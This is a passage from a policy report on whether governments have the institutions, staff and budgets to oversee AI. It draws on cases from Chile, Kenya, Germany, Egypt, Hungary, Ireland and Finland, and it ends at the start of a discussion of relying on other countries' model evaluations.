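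In Chile, then, behaviour changed without the formal institution, which is the opposite of mimicry. If Congress had passed the AI bill quickly, the law would have depended on an agency that was still being set up. Congress delayed the application of the data protection law until 1 December 2026, two years after its publication, to give the agency time to hire.

### How far UNESCO's assessments help

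In 2023, UNESCO published a method for judging how ready a country is to govern AI. It is meant to help governments apply UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI. A national team, usually local researchers working with UNESCO and a government counterpart, answers a long questionnaire on law, society, science and education, the economy and infrastructure. Some answers are statistics, such as the number of graduates in technical subjects, and others are written judgements. The team then consults officials, companies and civil society and drafts recommendations. Chile was the first country to finish, in 2023, and Brazil and Kenya have since taken part.

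One concern in Chile's assessment was the country's 1999 data protection law. Congress replaced the law the year after the assessment, but the replacement bill had been pending since 2017, so little of the change can be attributed to the assessment.

The assessments are useful on the national supply of skills. They are weaker on coordination, because much of what a questionnaire can record is whether a country has a strategy, a lead ministry or a committee, and a government practising mimicry would have all of these. The government also helps to produce the assessment, which gives the team access to officials but gives those officials some say in how their work appears. An audited account of 12 recruits and 46 inspections is better evidence of whether a particular regulator can do its job.

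### Can the law come first?

Kenya's data protection office is also the best argument for passing a law before there are staff to enforce it. Parliament passed the Data Protection Act in 2019, and the first commissioner took office in November 2020. Within the first year the office had 10 employees for 92 approved posts, according to The Standard, a Kenyan newspaper. The treasury had given it 11 million shillings, which the chair of the Senate's technology committee called insufficient. The office would have failed the mimicry test in 2021. By 2024–25 its budget was 78 times larger, and by January 2026 it had received 9,061 complaints and issued 184 compensation orders. The treasury would probably not have provided that money for an office that no law required.

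An AI commissioner's office might not grow in the same way, because complaints drove much of that growth. When a lender texts a borrower's relatives, the borrower complains, the office investigates, and the commissioner can show the treasury how many people are complaining. Unfair credit scores and fake videos would also bring complaints, but hardly anyone will complain that a frontier model has become better at designing pathogens. An AI law would therefore create demand for case officers and lawyers much sooner than for people who can read a model evaluation, and a parliament that wanted people with that skill would have to put the posts in the law or the budget.

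Copying the EU has one practical advantage for Kenya, which is that developers already write risk documents for Europe and could supply the same files with little extra work. Schwab and colleagues cite an argument by Christoph (2026) that developers can just as easily keep the full files for Europe and give other countries the minimum, since the model stays the same and only the paperwork differs. Kenya would need a law to demand the European version and staff to read it.

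Candidates are scarce too. Kenya's bill requires the AI commissioner to have a master's degree, ten years' experience in a relevant field and ten years in management. In August 2026, allAfrica reported, the Public Service Commission began looking for a new data protection commissioner, also with a master's degree and ten years' experience. The two offices would recruit from the same small groups of candidates and engineers. Adding an AI unit to the data protection office, as Brazil's bill does with the ANPD, would avoid this, but that office would also have privacy complaints to handle.

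The Senate committee prefers a policy first, but a policy can be mimicry as easily as a law can. Citizen Digital puts the cost of Kenya's national AI strategy for 2025–2030 at 152 billion shillings. One percent of that would fund the data protection office for nearly two years at its 2024–25 budget.

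## Germany and Egypt: what OECD reviews recommended and what followed

A national team answers a questionnaire for UNESCO's readiness assessments in Chile, Brazil and Kenya. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, uses its own analysts, and governments can ask it to review their whole AI policy. It published reviews of Germany and Egypt in 2024. Enough time has passed to see what the two governments did next, but it is harder to tell whether the OECD influenced them.

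### How the OECD reviews a country

Germany's ministries for labour, research and economic affairs invited the OECD review, and the labour ministry helped pay for it. The three ministries also ran the 2018 national AI strategy and were evaluating it themselves at the time, so the review was in effect a second opinion on their own work.

The OECD studied Germany in two phases. Between November 2022 and February 2023 it compared Germany with other countries on skills, research, business use, workplaces, regulation and public attitudes, mostly using data it already held. It then showed its preliminary results and recommendations to the three ministries. From July to October 2023 it looked more closely at business, government, health care and the environment, interviewing more than 90 people and visiting Germany four times. The first phase ended before OpenAI released GPT-4, and all of the evidence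 is now at least three years old.

The OECD's review was fairly blunt, although the German government commissioned it and so had some chance to soften it. The OECD wrote, for example, that the interior ministry was not building its new AI advisory centre fast enough. The review's reliance on officials for information was a bigger problem. In a 2021 survey by the federal audit office, the main obstacle to using AI in government was a lack of in-house expertise. Interior ministry officials told the OECD that this might no longer be true, because ministries had since trained and recruited people. The OECD reported both positions, but its own interviews produced mixed views, and settling the matter would have taken a new survey.

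Governments have no duty to act on the OECD's recommendations. According to *Hearing* (OECD, 2024), the head of the OECD's Berlin office presented the review to the digital committee of the Bundestag, the lower house of the German parliament, on 6 November 2024. Germany's governing coalition collapsed that evening, so the committee's members were soon campaigning for an early election.

### What the OECD found in Germany's ministries

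The OECD found that ministries handled most of their AI work separately and often under different rules. It considered the interior ministry the right body to issue common guidance, but the division of responsibility between that ministry and the others was unclear. Ministries had few regular ways to coordinate beyond a twice-yearly event.

Coordination with the 16 federal states (Länder) was also limited. AI expertise was concentrated in the federal ministries, and the OECD expected this to cause problems when the Länder had to help run regulatory sandboxes.

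The OECD was more positive about skills. Every ministry had set up a data lab, a small team of specialists, although public-sector pay made recruiting harder. Other civil servants often knew little about data or AI, and some interviewees wanted compulsory basic training.

Nobody was systematically tracking where the government used AI. The best list covered nearly 80 uses in more than 35 public bodies, and the government had compiled it to answer a question from opposition members of parliament rather than as part of its routine reporting.

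### The digital ministry and the AI law

The OECD's main advice on leadership was for Germany's Chancellery, the head of government's office, to coordinate policy on AI, data and digital networks, because the bodies in charge of each could not direct one another. The government that took office in May 2025 instead created a Federal Ministry for Digital Affairs and State Modernisation. The new ministry can bring several of these policies together, but it has no authority over the finance or health ministry. German industry had also asked for a digital ministry long before the OECD reported, so the OECD probably deserves little credit.

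The new ministry led work on Germany's law to implement the EU's AI Act. The cabinet adopted the bill on 11 February 2026, according to *AI Act kommt nach Deutschland* (2026), a release issued that day by the digital industry association Bitkom. The Bundestag had passed it by 12 June, according to ntv's *Bundesnetzagentur wird zentrale Aufsichtsbehörde für Künstliche Intelligenz in Deutschland* (2026), and the Bundesrat cleared it in July. The law entered into force on 29 July, four days short of a year after the EU's deadline.

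The law makes the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which already regulates telecoms and energy networks, the main market surveillance authority, single point of contact and complaints office. It will supervise AI in fields such as critical infrastructure, education and the management of workers (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). A coordination and competence centre inside the agency will help other authorities with difficult cases. BaFin, the financial supervisor, remains responsible for banks, and the authorities that already check products such as machines remain responsible for those products. The Dutch and Irish designs are similar.

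The government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026), limits the agency's independence in an unusual way. If the agency suspects that a federal tax authority's AI breaks the AI Act, it can enforce the rules only with the finance ministry's agreement. If the two cannot agree in time, the case passes to the finance ministry, which would then supervise its own tax administration.

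### Five recommendations two years later

Before the vote, the Bundestag's digital committee added several provisions to the bill, including evaluations and a register (Deutscher Bundestag, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung*, 2026). Several of the changes in the table come from the committee's version.

| OECD recommendation (2024) | What had happened by late 2026 |
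|---|---|
| Have the Chancellery coordinate digital, data and AI policy | The government created a digital ministry, which led the work on the AI law |
| Publish a roadmap with responsible bodies, budgets and milestones | For AI supervision only, the law names the bodies and sets dates for two evaluations, and the bill estimates the costs |
| Coordinate better with the Länder and cities | The law provides for a federal–Länder AI committee, but for supervisors only |
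| Consider basic training for civil servants who use AI or are affected by it | The agency's centre must offer training on applying the AI Act when needed |
| Consider a public, searchable register of the government's AI systems | The interior ministry had planned a first version for early 2024. The law adds a separate, non-public register of high-risk AI in critical infrastructure |

Four of the five rows show a narrower version of what the OECD recommended, limited to supervision under the AI Act. This is most likely because EU law required Germany to organise supervision, but nothing required it to train clerks or publish a list of its chatbots. The table probably understates progress, since ministries can issue guidance and run courses without legislation.

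The government must complete its first evaluation of the new structure within 18 months, by late January 2028. The postponed rules for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027, so this evaluation can cover about eight weeks of work under them. A fuller evaluation is due by July 2029 and must take account of the authorities' own views on whether they have enough money, equipment and staff. The government must report both to the Bundestag. This is a firmer check than the one that accompanies an OECD review, although the government will be judging its own design.

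### Posts and money

The bill contains unusually precise estimates of what supervision under the AI Act takes in a large country.

| Body | Planned posts |
|---|---|
| Federal Network Agency, specialist work | 33.2 |
| Federal Network Agency, support functions | 9.8 |
| Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), the cybersecurity agency | 13 |
| ZITiS, technical service provider for the federal security authorities | 8 |
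| Federal occupational safety institute, from 2027 | 5 |
| Total | 69 |

The total leaves out BaFin, which has its own funding rules, and the federal data protection commissioner. The opening part of the bill gives a cost of about €1 million a year for the commissioner but no number of posts.

Each ministry is supposed to fund the extra posts from its own budget, with the details left to future budget rounds, so whether these people are hired depends on later decisions. After the Bundesrat vote, TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies, called in *KI-MIG* for a fast build-up of supervisors. Its members sell testing and certification, so they stand to gain from strict supervision, but the concern about staffing is reasonable.

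The specialist posts at the Federal Network Agency would cost €3.68 million a year in pay, or about €111,000 each, compared with about €116,000 at the BSI. Both figures are close to the €120,000 assumed earlier for a model-testing team, so that estimate looks realistic for a German public body.

At 43 posts, the agency would also be about as large as that hypothetical testing team, but its staff will handle complaints, advise companies, run a sandbox, keep registers, coordinate other authorities and supervise products. Its president, Klaus Müller, described the agency as "an enabler and point of contact for the whole AI ecosystem". Testing frontier models remains the European AI Office's job. The closest the bill comes to funding a testing laboratory is a one-off €850,000 for ZITiS, partly for powerful workstations and analysis software. That would help with examining a suspicious product,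 but it is less than the €1.4 million a year that the hypothetical team would spend on rented chips.

The bill assigns the Länder and municipalities €33.1 million of about €49 million a year in extra administrative costs across Germany, an average of roughly €2 million per state. The Länder also supervise AI used by their own public bodies, and they can hand some supervision to the Federal Network Agency. Bitkom's *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* warned of a patchwork if the 16 states do not work together. The OECD had found the least AI expertise at state level, so a shortage of skilled staff is more likely to hold up supervision in the Länder than in the federal agency.

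### Egypt's review and its institutions

Egypt's review was part of a wider programme of cooperation with the OECD. The OECD (2024) organised the review around its ten AI principles, which cover areas such as transparency, safety and investment in research. In March 2021, Egypt had become the first Arab and African country to sign up to them. The OECD checked Egypt's policies against each principle, looked for gaps and compared the results with those of other countries. Like UNESCO's questionnaire, this method is better for finding missing policies than for judging whether an existing office does its job.

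Egypt had set up a National Council for Artificial Intelligence in 2019. In a governance framework issued after the review, the government divided the work as follows, according to Middle East AI News' *Egypt publishes AI governance framework & GenAI guidelines*:

- the council sets policy
- the communications ministry carries it out
- the Software Engineering Competence Centre checks whether AI systems conform to technical requirements
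- sector regulators apply the rules in their own fields

The framework's sources include the OECD's review and UNESCO's readiness assessment. This is better evidence of influence than there is for Germany, because someone in Cairo evidently read the review and used it in a government document. It is unclear which parts of the framework came from the OECD, though, and a government practising isomorphic mimicry would also list responsible bodies. The best sign that the design works would be the Competence Centre hiring testers and rejecting some systems.

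Egypt's national strategy for 2025–2030 sets a target of 30,000 AI professionals. The Egyptian Gazette reported that the council has also approved a governance work plan for 2026, which includes guidelines on AI applications for children, and that the government has launched a training programme for public institutions. An engineer at a Cairo start-up would count towards the target as much as one at the Competence Centre, so Egypt could reach it without any regulator gaining a specialist. A more promising source of expertise may be Karnak, Egypt's project to build an Arabic-language model. People who have trained a model can follow an evaluation of someone else's, and regulators could draw on them if the government allowed it.

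According to the International Science Council (2026), Egypt rose from 65th to 41st of 188 countries between 2024 and 2025 in the widely cited Government AI Readiness Index, compiled by the consulting firm Oxford Insights. Few administrations improve that much in a year, so new strategies and changes in scoring probably account for part of the rise. Germany's rank is another reason to read the index cautiously. It placed eighth of 193 in 2023, while the OECD was finding that its public services were less digital than those of comparable countries.

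Egypt may soon have two AI strategies. In September 2026 the planning minister, Ahmed Rostom, said that Egypt had begun work with the OECD on a five-year national AI strategy (Business Today Egypt, *Egypt works with OECD on five-year national AI strategy*, 2026). Middle East AI News found it unclear how this work relates to the 2025 strategy, which runs until 2030. The planning ministry may want an economic plan that fits inside the 2025 strategy. If it wants a replacement, officials who have just learned who does what will have to learn new roles.

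Local organisations can also use the OECD's standards to judge the government. *An Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Strategies in Egypt*, by the Egyptian rights group AFTE, measures the strategies against the OECD's principles, the OECD's work on AI in government and the EU's AI Act. Outside checks like this matter more where the government both commissions the official review and supplies much of the information for it.

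### Skills and evaluation in other governments

The OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* also compares governments' progress on a joint EU plan to promote AI development, investment and cooperation. The OECD surveyed and interviewed EU governments in 2024 and wrote a note on each member state. Governments' own answers are a large part of the evidence, and the notes were not designed to check whether Germany had followed the recommendations of its OECD review.

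The OECD's wider study, *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* (September 2025), found that most governments lacked processes for measuring the overall results of their own AI projects, according to Global Government Forum's *OECD urges governments to take ‘high-benefit, low-risk’ approach to AI* (2025). CADE's *OECD publishes new report on governing with artificial intelligence in government* lists skills shortages, old computer systems, trouble sharing data and lack of money as obstacles to extending successful projects. A ministry that cannot tell whether its own chatbot saves time will probably struggle to judge a developer's safety tests, which are harder to interpret.

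Büchel's *AI specialists in public administration*, a German Economic Institute study, found that 0.7 percent of German public administration job advertisements mentioned AI, less than half the private sector's share. In local government it was 0.3 percent, and in 43 percent of German counties no public body advertised a single AI-related job in 2025. Advertisements miss existing staff who retrain, and a mention of AI may only mean that the employer wants someone who can use a chatbot. But the pattern fits what the OECD heard in 2023, that there were specialists at the centre and few elsewhere. Public employers also rarely asked for AI skills in managers, who are most likely to decide how to respond to a warning.

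### What the reviews miss about frontier risks

The German ministries asked the OECD how well their AI strategy, which focused mainly on competitiveness and responsible use, was working. The OECD's list of threats to Germany therefore includes disinformation, biased systems, job losses, energy use and falling behind other economies, but not biological weapons, cyberattacks by AI or loss of control over AI. The key recommendations cover data, start-ups, computing power and political leadership. They do not cover testing models or receiving reports of serious incidents, so a government could follow them all and still have no staff able to understand an evaluation of Claude Mythos.

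The findings on coordination are more useful for safety, because the weak coordination that slowed the spread of AI in government would also slow a BSI warning about hospital software. The Länder are largely responsible for German hospitals, so the warning would have to pass through 16 state governments.

Measures of adoption are a poor substitute for measures of safety, because a government scores better as it uses more AI, and each new system is another that can fail or be attacked. Using AI teaches officials something about it, but a clerk who summarises letters with a language model learns very little about whether the same model can find flaws in the tax office's network.

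The OECD already interviews dozens of officials for each review, so it could measure readiness for frontier risks with fairly little extra work. It could ask how many staff have ever worked on a model evaluation, who would take the call if the European AI Office reported a dangerous model on a Saturday, and how long hospitals took to install the last urgent security update. Answers to the last question can be checked against maintenance logs, which makes it harder for a ministry to overstate its readiness. Germany's evaluators could ask the same questions before January 2028, since the law already requires them to look at how the authorities work together.

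## Foresight in Hungary, Ireland, Germany and Finland, and whether governments used it

Foresight is the organised study of possible futures to inform present decisions. Governments were running foresight exercises long before the OECD reviewed Germany and Egypt, so there has been more time to see what followed. Much foresight resembles frontier AI safety guidance because it deals with things that have not happened yet, and a minister who ignores it may face no consequences for years.

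Hungary and Ireland ran national technology foresight exercises at almost the same time, with very different results. In 2012, German federal agencies analysed how a pandemic of a SARS-like virus would affect the country. Finland has some of the most experienced foresight analysts in the world, so its record is the best test of whether good analysts are enough to get governments to use foresight.

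### Hungary's programme without a client

Hungary began its Technology Foresight Programme (TEP, its Hungarian initials) in 1997 under the OMFB, a state committee for technological development. According to *Review and Analysis of National Foresight* (2003), by the German research institute ITAS, it was the first such programme in any country then preparing to join the EU. Seven panels, later eight, each with 11 to 24 experts, covered subjects such as health, transport and information technology. They wrote background papers and scenarios looking 15 to 25 years ahead, and the organisers presented the results at more than 100 workshops.

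Most panels also ran a Delphi survey, in which experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see how the whole group answered, and then answer again. Anonymity lets people change their minds without embarrassment and keeps a famous professor from swaying the others. More than 2,000 experts took part. The panels insisted on more topics than the organisers had advised, so the questionnaires grew long and fewer people returned them. The panels made little use of the answers, partly because they lacked people who could analyse the data in depth.

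The best evidence on what followed is PREST's *Evaluation of the Hungarian Technology Foresight Programme (TEP)* (2004). PREST, a science policy institute at the University of Manchester, led an international panel that interviewed 22 senior people and collected 62 questionnaires. Two thirds of the questionnaires came from people who had sat on the programme's panels or steering group, and even they thought it had changed little beyond their own thinking. Of the 57 who rated its effect on long-term thinking, 35 called it high or very high. Only 12 of 53 said the same about public policy, and 5 of 51 about research in industry.

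At first the evaluators also concluded that the government had carried out few of the recommendations, but they changed their minds after more interviews. The transport ministry's policy echoed passages from the programme, and the health ministry had copied exact sentences into its national health plan. A new law followed the recommendations of the panel on information technology, telecoms and media, and the government had introduced environmental taxes on emissions and energy. The agriculture ministry discussed its panel's proposals but used none of them.

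The copied sentences are good evidence that officials consulted the reports while drafting, but weaker evidence that the programme changed any decision, since its panels also wrote down ideas already circulating in Hungary. The evaluators made this point themselves, but thought the programme had almost certainly taken many of the ideas further.

The evaluators did not blame the panels or their methods for the lack of direct results. Parliamentary committees discussed the reports, and officials from several ministries attended meetings about them at the prime minister's office, so the government knew what was in them. But the programme had "no clear client base that felt its questions were being answered", and the OMFB had little influence over the ministries that would have had to act on health or transport. The panels formed in March and April 1998, according to *Technology Foresight on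 Transport*, a Hungarian engineering article, and a new government came in after an election that May. The OMFB then changed radically, which left the results without an advocate.

Attila Havas, the programme's director, came to a similar conclusion in *Terminology and Methodology for Benchmarking Foresight Programmes* (2005). He argued that foresight must involve people who can change their own organisations' strategies and must end in tangible measures, because otherwise nobody carries out the vision. The evaluators also interviewed Havas, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

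Hungary's foresight recommendations were hard to act on. Havas explains in *Evolving foresight in a small transition economy* that the programme put more weight on social and economic needs than on technology. The steering group issued 22 recommendations and chose not to rank them. The three that participants rated highest were among the broadest, such as an appeal for knowledge-intensive development that also protects social cohesion. An official would have to decide what to fund or change before acting on that appeal.

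Putting the ministries in charge of the panels might have led to more action but worse advice. Many interviewees valued the programme because it looked across whole sectors, and the evaluators thought that reporting directly to ministries could have narrowed the experts' thinking. They recommended finding a government client for each future exercise before it began. They also warned that Hungary was already losing the expertise it had built up, only five years after the programme ended.

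### Ireland's exercise and its £560 million

In March 1998 Ireland's science minister, Noel Treacy, asked the Irish Council for Science, Technology and Innovation (ICSTI) to run a similar exercise. Brian Sweeney, the head of Siemens in Ireland, led it, and eight panels finished their reports in little more than a year. In ICSTI's overview, *Technology Foresight Ireland* (1999), the council's chairman promised to meet government departments over the following months to discuss their responses.

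One of the main recommendations, to set up a fund for research in key technologies, was something a minister could do. In March 2000 the government announced a fund of 560 million Irish pounds to support research in biotechnology and in information and communications technology from 2000 to 2006 (Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment, *Technology Foresight Fund*, 2000). A new body, Science Foundation Ireland, managed the fund as part of Forfás, the state's industrial policy agency, and became a separate legal body in 2003.

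Published accounts give different figures for the size of the fund. The Irish Scientist Year Book (2003) gives €711 million, Science Foundation Ireland's *Technology Foresight Ireland Report* gives €646 million, and ERCIM News' *Irish Government invests over EUR 635 Million in Basic Research* (2000) gives over €635 million. The correct figure for the whole fund as announced is €711 million, which is £560 million at Ireland's fixed rate of about €1.27 to the pound. The lowest figure, €635 million, equals £500 million. The foundation may have controlled only that much of the fund, but the accounts do not explain the difference or the €646 million figure.

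It is harder to say how much of this money Ireland would have spent anyway. Sweeney and the council's chairman presented their findings directly to the cabinet. According to The Irish Times' *500m for science research*, the deputy prime minister, Mary Harney, called this presentation central to the government's agreement to fund the foundation. She may have overstated its influence, since politicians like to credit expert advice for expensive decisions, but few advisory councils address a cabinet, and the government followed the recommendation closely.

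However, the fund was 29 percent of the £1.95 billion that the national development plan set aside for research and innovation, and other research funding grew too. The Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment's *State Expenditure on Science and Technology 2000* shows public research funding rising from £147.7 million in 1999 to £232.9 million in 2000. The new fund supplied £25 million of that £85.2 million increase, while the education department's extra money for university research came to £31 million. Ireland's economy was booming, and several departments were spending more on research at the same time.

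The exercise probably did more to determine how Ireland spent the new research money than whether there was any. Without it, Ireland would very likely still have spent more on research, but perhaps not through a new foundation devoted to two technologies.

Ireland's advice was also unusually easy to accept. Universities would receive the money, and companies such as Intel and Ericsson publicly welcomed the advice. The government had money to spend, and the same coalition was in office from 1997 until after the 2002 election, so the ministers who had asked for the advice were still there to receive it. If a government stockpiles masks or tests AI models, no comparable group receives money, apart from a few suppliers.

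### Germany's 2012 pandemic scenario

German law requires the federal government to tell the Bundestag every year what its risk analyses for civil protection have found. For 2012 a steering committee of federal ministries chose an extreme flood and a pandemic. The Robert Koch Institute, the federal public health agency, led the work on the pandemic, and the results are in Bundestag paper 17/12051, Bundesregierung's *Bericht zur Risikoanalyse im Bevölkerungsschutz 2012* (2013). (The Bundesregierung is the federal government.)

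The analysts invented a virus called "Modi-SARS", which passes from wild animals to people at markets in Southeast Asia. Ten infected people bring it to Germany. One goes to work at a trade fair in the north, and another returns to university in the south. The analysts assumed that each infected person infects three others on average, and that quarantine, school closures and cancelled events reduce this to 1.6 for about a year. Even with these measures, about 6 million people are ill at once when the first wave peaks, around day 300. Two more waves follow before a vaccine arrives after three years, and at least 7.5 million people die.

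Several parts of the scenario pointed to things that authorities could prepare:

- Industry cannot meet the demand for protective equipment, medicines and disinfectant.
- The control measures delay the first peak from about day 170 to day 300, and the country can use that time to make and distribute protective equipment.
- Hospitals have to turn away patients who need intensive care. Germany had no guidelines for choosing between patients in a pandemic, and the analysts advised working on this before a crisis.

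COVID-19 was far less deadly than Modi-SARS, and the first vaccines arrived within a year. The German government correctly stressed in 2020 that the two viruses differed substantially, but this matters little for masks, which ran short anyway.

### Who had to act on it

The analysts wrote that the responsible political authorities next had to judge which risks to accept, which the analysis itself had not done. Under the constitution, the federal government protects civilians in war, while the Länder handle other disasters, plan hospital capacity and enforce most infection law. So most of the work fell to the 16 state governments, which received the scenario for information. But the federal steering committee was also supposed to judge what action the results called for.

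The Bundestag's interior committee put the paper on its agenda three times in 2013 and discussed it on 17 June, about three months before a federal election. By December the new Bundestag had received the next report, the Bundesregierung's *Bericht zur Risikoanalyse im Bevölkerungsschutz 2013* (2013), which covered a winter storm and a storm surge.

The German government reviewed all its risk analyses in April 2019, months before the first COVID-19 cases. Of the six hazards it had studied, the pandemic scenario did the most damage to people and the economy. According to the Bundesregierung's *Bericht zur Risikoanalyse im Bevölkerungsschutz 2017* (2019), the analysts had begun to include recommendations only in 2015, so experts had to add some to the pandemic analysis afterwards. Germany had still not done a technical comparison of what it had with what it would need. The government wrote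 that nobody could work out the costs for the federal budget without that comparison. It also wrote that the Länder had no obligation to take part in the process.

In July 2020 the German federal government answered questions from Die Linke, a left-wing opposition party, about what it had done since 2012. It said it knew of no assessments or preparations that any of the Länder had made based on the analysis, and that it had no power to check. When asked whether it had built up stores of masks, medicines or disinfectant as a result, it named none. Federal ministries had worked on the 2017 version of the national pandemic plan, but the Länder did not have to report whether they had implemented it.

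The head of the disinfectant manufacturers' association told a television programme that the analysis never reached manufacturers. The government replied that it had published the report, so any industry group could have used it. To do so, a manufacturer would have had to look for supply forecasts in an annex to a parliamentary paper on civil protection. Similarly, a hospital official would have to find the warning about software flaws in the International AI Safety Report.

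The analysis did lead to action on food supply. The government said the findings, along with other research, had contributed to a 2017 law that lets the agriculture ministry ration food in a crisis. The ministry had the legal power to act and a bill in which it could use the findings. This answer was a chance for the government to defend itself, so it probably covers most of what the analysis led to.

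Germany was still able to respond to the pandemic despite its poor use of the scenario. By 13 July 2020, 37 percent of intensive care beds were free, and the government could point to existing plans that had guided its response. Hospital capacity built for ordinary reasons probably did more good that spring than better follow-up to the 2012 analysis would have. Better follow-up would have helped most with masks and other protective equipment.

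Administrative capacity was not the main obstacle. More epidemiologists at the Robert Koch Institute might have improved the model, but they could not have bought masks for a hospital in Saxony. The federal government could not give the Länder orders, which explains part of the inaction but not why the federal side had still not finished its own technical assessment after six years.

### Finland's impact gap

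Finland's parliament has had a Committee for the Future since 1993, each government writes a report on the future, and ministries employ professional foresight staff. Even so, Finland asked the European Commission and the OECD for help in building anticipation into how it governs, according to *Anticipatory Innovation Governance Model and Regional Innovation Ecosystems*. The OECD assessed the Finnish system in 2020 and 2021.

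The OECD called Finland's foresight system one of the most advanced in the world but found "considerable gaps". The OECD's *Anticipatory Innovation Governance Model in Finland* lists the "impact gap" first among six main challenges. Finland produced plenty of good foresight, but officials did not connect it well to strategy, budgets or experiments. One reason was that they lacked time to work out what a study meant for their own field.

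OPSI, the OECD team that works on innovation in government, groups the causes under "agency" (roughly, whether officials are able to work in this way) and "authorising environment" (roughly, whether the institutions around them allow and expect it). More training for analysts would help only with agency.

*Monitoring of the operating environment* (2022), by Finland's national audit office, separately reached a result similar to the OECD's. It found that foresight in central government was "not yet consistent or systematic" in its purpose, objectives, methods or outputs. The separate result is useful because the OECD had a reason to find a gap, as it was developing a model of "anticipatory innovation governance" with Finland as its test case. Any government would also probably show a gap when compared with an ideal. Neither the OECD nor the auditors seem to have counted decisions that foresight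 changed, so the size of the gap is unknown.

Later events suggest that the diagnosis had little effect. After the April 2023 election, Finland's next government saved money by cutting a research programme that the prime minister's office had run to serve the cabinet's agenda. SGI, a project that compares how countries govern, reports in *Capacity for Strategic Foresight and Anticipatory Innovation* that Finland does not treat foresight as a basic skill when it recruits and trains senior civil servants. Long-term governance hub's *Towards Long-Term Governance*, a Finnish white paper written after the UN's 2024 Summit of the Future, still uses the term "impact gap" for the distance between knowledge and decisions.

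Skilled analysts are therefore not enough, but governments still need them. A ministry without analysts would have had no foresight to use, and Finland's analysts made it possible to see the gap between foresight and its use.

### When governments use advice

| | Hungary | Ireland | Germany | Finland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked for the work | State technology committee | Science minister | Federal ministries, under a legal duty | The government, as a routine task |
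| Money attached | No dedicated fund | £560 million | None | None, and a later government cut related research |
| Owner of the results | None after the sponsor changed | Enterprise ministry, then a new foundation | Split between federal level and Länder | No consistent arrangement |
| Elections | New government weeks after the panels formed | Same coalition before and after | Federal election three months after the committee's discussion | New government a year after the OECD's report |
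| Follow-up | Outside evaluation in 2004 | Council began a review of progress in 2003 | Federal summary in 2019, opposition questions in 2020 | National audit in 2022 |

Ireland had nearly every favourable condition at once, so it is hard to tell which mattered most. Its foresight advice was also to spend more on research, which is popular, whereas preparing for a disaster mostly costs money. A comparison of four countries cannot separate these explanations.

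Comparisons within a single country are more useful, because the authors, the quality of the work and the date stay the same. In Germany, the findings on food went to a ministry that could write a law, and the law passed. The findings on hospitals and masks concerned 16 state governments that had no duty to reply, and the federal government could not name a single result. In Hungary, the health ministry used its panel's work and the agriculture ministry did not. The two ministries differed in other ways, but the pattern in both countries suggests that advice is much more likely to be used when it reaches an office that has the power to act on it and is already planning to change something.

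Money alone would not have been enough. If the German government had set aside €100 million for pandemic preparation in 2013 without deciding who should spend it, the Länder and the federal ministries could have argued over it until 2020. A body with responsibility for preparation but no budget could at least have asked for funding.

Elections reduce the use of foresight less than the table suggests. Hungarian officials went on using the programme's text long after the government that began it had left office, because civil servants keep files and need wording for new documents. A clear page that a drafter can copy stays useful even if the ministers who asked for the study lose office. This is a modest argument for writing short national summaries of AI safety guidance, which most governments could afford. Each summary would include a proposed sentence for hospital rules or procurement contracts.

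Requiring a response to risk analyses might help more. The German government must report its analyses to parliament, but nobody has to report what they did about them. Parliament could require the responsible ministry to state within six months which findings it accepts, who will act on them and by when, and why it rejects the others. This would have shown in 2013, while there was still time to ask again, that the Länder had not replied, though it would not force a minister to buy masks.

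The same duty would suit the International AI Safety Report. Like the German scenario, the report leaves the judgement to others, and in most mid-sized states no office is responsible for it.

### Why ignored warnings are a bad sample

Studies of ignored warnings usually start with a disaster and look for the people who predicted it. Germany's 2012 pandemic scenario became famous because a pandemic followed. The German government also analysed a snowmelt flood, a winter storm, a storm surge, a release from a nuclear power plant and a chemical release, but far fewer people have asked what the Länder did about those analyses.

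Suppose a government receives 100 serious warnings and acts on 20 of them. Suppose also that one in 20 warnings comes true within a decade, whether or not the government acted on it. Four of the 80 ignored warnings then come true, as does one of the 20 that the government acted on. Because the government had prepared for that one, it does little harm and nobody investigates it. The other four events lead to inquiries, and each inquiry finds that the government ignored a warning.

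If the government had instead acted on 60 warnings and ignored 40, two of the ignored warnings would have come true, and the inquiry would have found the same thing. Anyone who read only the inquiries would conclude in either case that governments never listen, although the second government acted on three times as many warnings. The inquiries also leave out the warnings that the government ignored without anything going wrong, 76 in the first case and 38 in the second.

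Governments were right to ignore some of those warnings, because acting on a warning costs money and the harm may not arrive. The swine flu pandemic of 2009 was milder than many had feared, and the German Länder were left with vaccine that nobody wanted. According to the Bundesregierung (2012), both the Bundesrat and the state health ministers wanted the federal government to pay for it. Any state health minister who read about Modi-SARS in 2013 had good reason to be wary of paying for preparations again.

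The analysts' own numbers still suggest that ignoring this scenario was a mistake. They expected a pandemic on this scale once in 100 to 1,000 years. Suppose that stocks of masks and other protective equipment would have prevented only 1 percent of the 7.5 million deaths, or 75,000. The stocks would then save an average of

75,000 / 1,000 = 75 to 75,000 / 100 = 750 lives a year.

If the stocks cost €100 million a year, or about €1.25 per resident, each life saved costs roughly €130,000 to €1.3 million. Many rich countries spend that much to prevent a road death. The 1 percent and the €100 million are guesses, but the calculation is more likely to understate the stocks' value than overstate it, because they would also have helped in milder and more frequent epidemics.

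A minister cannot make the same estimate for most frontier AI risks. The German analysts could use past epidemics to estimate how often a new virus spreads around the world, but there is no such record for AI systems that help to make weapons or escape human control. Without one, a ministry's written reasons may be the only way to tell whether it ignored a warning or considered it carefully and rejected it.

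## Whether states can rely on evaluations done elsewhere

A government that wants to know how dangerous a new AI model is needs somebody to test it, because there are no past cases to consult. Many mid-sized states can afford the 40-person testing team costed earlier at €6.8 million a year, but would find it very hard to recruit. The alternative is reliance, in which a regulator uses another regulator's assessment to make its own decision.

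### The argument and its premises

The case for reliance has three premises:

1. A model's dangerous capabilities are much the same in every country, because the same model answers people in Oslo and in Nairobi.
2. Testing a model costs about the same whatever the size of the country, and few people can do it.
3. No other government will protect a country's hospitals, power grid and banks for it.

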